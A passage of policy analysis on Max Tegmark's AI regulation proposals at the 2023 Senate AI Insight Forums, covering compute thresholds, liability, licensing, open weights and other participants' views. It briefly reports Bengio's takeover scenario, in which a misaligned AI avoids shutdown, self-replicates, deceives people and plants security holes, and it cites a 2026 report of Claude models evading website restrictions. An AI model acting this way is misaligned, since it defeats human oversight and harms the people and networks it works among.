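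If training one of those models had taken 9 × 10^25 operations, Anthropic would not have had to report it under Biden's original threshold, however good it was at hacking. A less skilled model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have triggered the full set of reports. As methods improve, the same threshold would miss increasingly capable models. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take fewer than 4 × 10^24 three years later.

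Commerce could have lowered the threshold in Biden's executive order, which told it to update the criteria regularly. The FRONTIER Act looks less flexible, because its summary mentions a power to raise the compute threshold by rule but none to lower it. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, and at its size it would have to undergo annual audits and publish a safety framework. But the bill requires transparency reports for individual frontier models, so most of the 2026 Claude models would not need one.

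Tegmark never specified a number, so Kaplan's disclosure counts against the particular threshold more than against his proposal. It also leaves the case for registering hardware mostly intact, because Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But it makes classification harder, because a regulator can know the planned compute before training starts, but compute has become a poor guide to ability. Trump's order relies on testing ability directly, at least for hacking, which requires a working model.

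### Liability

Tegmark also wanted developers of advanced general-purpose AI to be liable for harm their systems cause. He does not say whether a victim would have to show that the developer was careless. This matters because someone harmed by a model may have no way to find out what precautions the company took or what a reasonable company would have done. Under strict liability, the victim would only have to prove that the system caused the harm.

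His request to exclude AI-generated content from Section 230 is more specific. Section 230 shields online services from claims over information that *another* party provided, but it treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information as a provider. A company whose model composes an answer seems at least partly responsible for it, so the existing text already gives the exclusion some support. A chatbot that quotes a web page word for word is a harder case, and a clear rule would save victims years of argument. In June 2023, four months before the forum, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove the shield for generative AI, but it expired without becoming law.

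An early court case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, dealt with other questions. A mother sued the makers of the Character.AI chatbot service after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court issued a ruling in the case that would bind other courts.

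In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley proposed a broader bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. The FRONTIER Act instead relies on fines sought by federal and state attorneys general. It also preserves generally applicable state laws, so ordinary negligence and product claims would probably survive.

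Tegmark argues that liability brings the profit motive into line with public safety. This works well for harms a company can afford to pay for, but badly for the catastrophes he fears most. If a developer with $100 billion in assets has a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. But the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $100 million. A $300 million safety measure that removed the danger would therefore be worth buying for society's sake, but would lose the company money. Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap if insurers were willing to sell it. Tegmark also needs licences because nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

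### A central regulator and safety research

Tegmark wanted one federal body to monitor and regulate general-purpose AI, while existing agencies handled narrow AI in their own fields. Banking regulators, for instance, could oversee a lending algorithm under their existing rules. The central body would advise these agencies and coordinate the response to an emergency.

When the forums ended, Schumer said that Congress would draft "bipartisan, comprehensive legislation", as Lazzaro (2023) reported in *2023’s most pleasant surprise*. But the roadmap that he and the other hosts published in May 2024 proposed no new regulator and left most decisions, including whether developers needed clearer liability standards, to committees. Tegmark praised the roadmap for recognising the risks of powerful AI, but he complained that the United States was "already far behind Europe" on policy and called for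 binding regulation.

Later proposals differ widely on how much power such a body should have. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license auditors, keep the register of developers and receive incident reports, but could write only a narrow set of rules. Sanders and Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced development. Trump's June order instead divided the work mainly among the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency.

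Research money was the easiest of Tegmark's requests to support, since it restricts nobody. He wanted more federal funding for technical safety work, reliable ways to measure risk, and countermeasures against misuse, but didn't specify an amount. The Senate roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation. Safety testing was only one item in that total, alongside much else that could make AI more powerful. In his order, Trump asked budget officials to find existing grants that could pay for AI tools to detect software vulnerabilities. Those tools would help with one of the dangers Tegmark listed, but not with controlling a superintelligent system.

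## How did the other participants respond?

The October meeting was closed, so the only direct reactions to Tegmark come from interviews people gave afterwards. The other participants' written statements show where they disagreed with him, but they aren't replies to him, because participants wrote them before the meeting. The AI company Cohere, for example, dated its statement two days before it.

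### In the room in October

Tegmark told reporters that he had tried without success to raise the danger of superintelligence. "I'm the only one that really brought up the subject," he said in FedScoop's *Sen. Chuck Schumer’s second AI Insight Forum covers increased R&D funding* (2023), adding that another speaker had explicitly told the room not to discuss it. Henshall (2023) reports in TIME that this speaker "shut him down". Tegmark said he felt as if he were in *Don't Look Up*, a film about astronomers whose warnings of an approaching comet are dismissed. In the Washington Examiner's account, the speaker only "recommended" leaving the topic alone. All three accounts come from Tegmark, and none names the speaker.

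Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor and former White House adviser, told VentureBeat that issues like existential risk "came up but didn't dominate". Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, said the conversation was "luckily" more nuanced than a clash of extremes. Unlike Tegmark, both were pleased that existential risk didn't dominate. Neither mentioned anyone silencing him, but their accounts are compatible with his, because the subject would still have come up if one guest raised it and another dismissed it.

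Most of the discussion was about other topics. Ylli Bajraktari, who heads a technology and national security non-profit, told FedScoop that the forum concentrated on research funding, skilled workers and safeguards. Venkatasubramanian told Henshall that everyone raised a hand when Schumer asked who thought AI innovation needed significant federal funding.

Licensing was much less popular, at least with Evan Smith, chief executive of the supply-chain company Altana. He told VentureBeat that "the most extreme positions" included a new federal agency to "regulate and license all things AI". He was glad to hear firm objections, because he did not want five or six companies to control the technology. Smith didn't say who had proposed the agency. Tegmark's written proposal is more limited, since it would leave much of narrow AI to existing regulators, but Smith's remark is the closest thing on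 record to a response to Tegmark's main request.

The guests did not oppose regulation in general. Henshall reported that Venkatasubramanian was "pleasantly surprised" by how forcefully business people argued for it. Senator Rounds told FedScoop that he would like a federal counterpart to ASTM, an organisation that publishes voluntary technical standards, to act as a "good referee". As he described it, this body would give federal agencies technical help, a much weaker role than having the power to refuse a licence.

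### Does regulation help innovation?

Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under Biden, came closest to Tegmark on innovation, the forum's official theme. Nelson (2023) argued in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation* that regulation often spurs "true innovation", which she defined, much as Tegmark did, by whether it makes society better off.

Her examples support Tegmark's case better than his own story about Three Mile Island. She writes that the Clean Air Act encouraged carmakers to adopt catalytic converters and that federal noise rules led to quieter aircraft. In both cases regulation produced a better product, whereas his nuclear example at most shows that an accident can hurt an industry. Her examples are hard to apply to AI, however, because engineers can measure exhaust fumes and noise, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a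 superintelligent system is safe.

Nelson also wrote that "now is not the time to pause". She may have been rebuking the pause letter, but she could equally have meant that legislators shouldn't wait, since she told Congress to act in her next sentence. She wanted data protection, audits, a duty of care and laws against algorithmic discrimination. She did not ask for licences or mention extinction.

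### Fear as a distraction

Other guests thought talk of extinction was doing harm. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Cohere, the company run by Aidan Gomez, called existential fear a distraction from problems such as bias, misinformation and the protection of sensitive data, and suggested that the distraction was "convenient" for incumbents. Andrew Ng, in *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, his statement for the December forum, worried that Congress and the White House would spend their limited time for AI on the wrong dangers.

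Tegmark has a partial answer. The audits he proposes would cover reliability and ethical problems as well as catastrophic ones, and his liability rule would cover ordinary harms. But he does not say what Congress should prioritize if it can pass only one bill.

He responds more directly to Cohere's preference for regulating AI sector by sector, arguing that general-purpose AI spans the agencies' jurisdictions and poses risks that none of them was set up to handle. Cohere accepted that regulators might formally evaluate models once the methods had matured.

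### Regulatory capture

The suspicion about incumbents is harder for Tegmark to answer. Ng argues that large companies exaggerate AI's dangers to obtain licensing rules that "pull up the ladder" behind them. This would be regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it was supposed to restrain. If a licence cost $10 million a year, for example, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half.

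Tegmark never mentions this problem. He blames the leading companies for a reckless race, so he isn't trying to help them, but a rule can protect big companies whatever its author intended. He also relies on warnings from Altman, Hassabis and Amodei to show that the danger is real, and those warnings are weaker evidence if the executives had a commercial reason to give them.

Tegmark could have answered much of the objection by exempting smaller developers, as the FRONTIER Act later did with its revenue and spending thresholds. His proposed licence covers "highly-capable" systems, which would probably exclude most start-ups, but he doesn't define the term. It also covers narrow AI for high-risk uses, which a small company might well build.

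Arguments about motive apply to the critics too, though such arguments don't help determine how dangerous AI is. Cohere was competing with OpenAI and Google, and asked for tax credits for businesses that bought AI from "emerging market participants". Ng thought non-profits had an incentive to invent phantoms so they could raise money to fight them, but he runs an AI investment fund himself.

### Open models

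The most concrete disagreement was about publishing model weights. In *Written Statement by Steve Case*, Steve Case (2023) urged senators to "tread lightly" on slowing open-source AI. Case, who co-founded the internet company AOL, compared AI to the telephone network under AT&T. AT&T defended its monopoly as less risky than a market with many phone companies. Case wrote that AOL got its chance only after regulators made the phone companies open their networks. He feared that worries about AI would persuade Congress to trust a few large companies again.

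The phone network comparison is good on market power but weaker on safety, because regulators could have changed the rules later if they had opened the network too far, but nobody can recall published weights. Tegmark would limit publication only where an audit showed the need, so many open models could presumably still be released.

Stella Biderman's argument in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem* is harder to answer because she agrees that AI safety is "a real and pressing issue". EleutherAI is a non-profit that trained and published early open alternatives to GPT-3. Biderman argues that the filters on commercial models do more to make them look safe than to make them safe. Outsiders struggle to check this because companies keep training data secret and regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test the models' limits. With EleutherAI's models, anyone can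 search the training data to see whether an answer is new or copied.

Much of what Biderman wants published is data and evaluation code, which Tegmark does not ask to restrict, but they disagree about model weights. Tegmark wants more safety research, though much of it depends on open models. For example, inneratom-ai's 2026 measurements of neurons used 23 of them. The independent auditors Tegmark proposes could examine the inside of a closed model, but he makes no provision for other researchers. Congress could require developers to give those researchers supervised access, but this would not satisfy Biderman, who wants work that anyone can reproduce.

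The December guests made stronger arguments on both sides. In his written statement, Stuart Russell (2023) said open models dramatically increase the risk of misuse because removing their guardrails is trivial. He wanted every copy to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. Someone who can remove guardrails could probably remove that code too, unless the hardware enforced it.

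Yoshua Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, wanted a regulator, not a company's chief executive, to decide whether a powerful model could be open. But he shared Case's fear of concentrated power. He proposed several publicly funded non-profit laboratories in different democracies, which would share information and help defend against any AI that went rogue. This proposal fills a gap in Tegmark's statement, but it would also mean more laboratories working on the kind of system Tegmark wanted to hold back.

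### The "solved" black box

Some investors claimed that one of the main safety worries had already been solved. Martin Casado, a general partner at Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* (2023) that open-source software is secure because so many people examine it. He acknowledged the complaint that AI models are black boxes whose reasoning nobody can explain, but wrote that recent advances "have now solved this problem". Andreessen, who attended the October forum, signed a letter to President Biden that made the same claim.

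The claim was false, as Casado later admitted. Russell told the same forum that the internals of these models were "largely impossible to understand", and the problem remains unsolved in 2026 despite progress. The error also weakens Casado's argument for openness, because a file of model weights contains billions of numbers rather than code that a programmer can check for mistakes.

### The December forum

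Six weeks after Tegmark's complaint, the senators devoted a forum to the subject without him. They spent the first hour on risks and the second on solutions. Miller said the discussion drew an unusually large crowd of guests and staff, but the tracker lists only two senators besides the four hosts. About 20 senators had attended some part of the October session.

Schumer began by asking each of the 17 participants for their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He also asked for their "p(hope)", and allowed 30 seconds for both. Bourgon's p(doom) was in double digits, but he told Miller that the exact number hardly mattered, because one in two, one in four and one in six were all "unacceptably high".

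Russell rejected Schumer's question about the probability of doom, saying that doom was a decision problem and that the senators were not predicting the weather. He has a point, because the probability depends on what governments do, but governments still need some idea of the odds to decide how much a precaution is worth. Schumer could have asked for two probabilities, one if Congress did nothing and one if it required licences.

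Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also declined to give a figure. She put the risk in the same range as other hypothetical dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.

Several people answered zero, and Russell told Miller that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. He also thought nobody was entitled to be sceptical without knowing how to control such systems. That goes too far, since someone could reasonably doubt that anyone will build such systems soon.

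The participants also discussed whether alarm about AI was a cover for regulatory capture. Attendees told Miller that the group swiftly rejected the idea, but the rejection can't have been unanimous, because Ng and Casado had both made the argument in writing. It also doesn't rule out regulatory capture, because sincere people can still propose rules that favour large companies.

Okezue Bell, president of the advocacy group Fidutam, said one of the most contentious topics was whether artificial general intelligence should be the main doomsday worry. Many participants thought dealing with present harms would also reduce later ones. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* also reported a clear divide over the size of the danger. Senator Young told reporters there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and wanted a method for measuring them. Tegmark had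 asked for money to develop such a method.

### The written positions

Senator Schumer's office lists statements from 15 of the 17 participants. The table compares seven of them on the issues that matter most to Tegmark's case. The seven include *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) and statements by two sceptics about Tegmark's priorities, Omaar (2023) and Janet Haven (*Written Statement of Janet Haven*, 2023). Haven directs Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects. A blank cell means the participant took no position in the statement.

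| Participant | Extinction risk | Licensing | Liability | Compute oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Loss of control could endanger all humanity | For: developer must prove safety before full training and deployment | | For: registration above an adjustable threshold |
| Russell | Possible with present understanding | For: developer must prove safety before release | | Brief mention of hardware controls |
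| Bourgon | Most likely outcome if alignment is unsolved | For: new office to license frontier development | Clarify who is liable, and set a duty to evaluate models | For: chip registry and monitored clusters |
| Ng | Sees no plausible path | Against: would lock in large companies | | Against: compute is a poor measure of risk |
| Casado | Claims lack data | Against: incumbents would exploit it | | |
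| Omaar | Uncertain, but worth preparing for | | | |
| Haven | Possible but unprovable | | | |

At the December forum, which Tegmark did not attend, Bengio and Russell also wanted the developer to carry the burden of proof, and both compared this to the way governments regulate medicines. Russell cited Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* among works on how people could lose control of AI. Only Bourgon discussed liability.

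Bengio also explained how a disaster might happen, which Tegmark's statement did not. Developers reward an AI for good behaviour but can't verify which goals it has learned. A capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. It could copy itself to other computers as a worm does, deceive people, acquire resources and plant security holes in important networks. Alternatively, companies and governments might hand over one decision after another to AI to keep up with their rivals, until people had little control left. Bengio acknowledged that no one could be fully confident about dangers that researchers had not reproduced in a laboratory.

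Ng asked for this sort of step-by-step scenario, with a probability for each step. He gave an example covering the next hundred years, with less than a 0.1 per cent chance that a leading system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity. He put the chance that other AI systems fail to expose or stop it at less than 1 per cent, and the chance that it gains the means to carry out the goal at less than 1 per cent. Multiplying the three gives a chance of less than one in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable.

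The method is useful, but the second and third probabilities have to assume that the first step has already happened. If it has, a leading developer's safety methods have failed, and rival systems trained in similar ways may be unreliable too. If those two probabilities were 20 per cent each, the answer would be one in 25,000, or 400 times higher. That answer would still cover only one route to extinction and leave out Bengio's gradual handover.

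Ng supported his first number by saying that advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. Anthropic's 2026 report of Claude models working around restrictions on real websites suggests that a model can know this and still not comply. Ng also objected to judging risk by compute, which he compared to regulating electric motors by horsepower. This objection has held up better, because some of Anthropic's most advanced models of 2026 fell below the compute threshold in Biden's order. Bengio, too, called compute a proxy, and wanted the threshold to change as the technology became more efficient.

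In her statement, Omaar developed her comparison with particle accelerators, recalling the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The comparison is a fair warning about frightening stories, but physicists could check that fear because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. There is no such record for superintelligence. Omaar did not dismiss the risk, and proposed an institute to develop tests for artificial general intelligence and plan a response in case anyone builds it.

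Haven argued that hypothetical AI threats are "by definition, unprovable and unfalsifiable". Like Tegmark, who had used a definition to show that superintelligence can't be controlled, she made the mistake of relying on a definition to settle the question. Researchers can test parts of the threat, including whether models deceive their operators or resist shutdown. Haven's practical case is stronger. She wanted mandatory testing, impact assessments and the option not to use a system that fails them, mainly to address the harms AI already causes. These rules would also help catch new dangers, and they overlap with Tegmark's audits, although she never mentions a licence.

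Two leading AI companies also took part. OpenAI sent Aleksander Mądry, its head of preparedness, and Anthropic sent Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) compared AI's possible impact to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and thought this impact could begin within the decade.

Schumer ended the session by listing four points on which he thought everyone could agree (*Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, 2023). He said that AI had both great promise and serious risks, and that competition among open-source developers could improve safety if the leading companies became more open. He also said that government had to enforce guardrails against a race to the bottom, and that alignment research was "key to decreasing existential risk". It is doubtful that everyone agreed on the last point, because Ng saw no plausible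 path to extinction. Schumer's list did not include licences, liability or compute.
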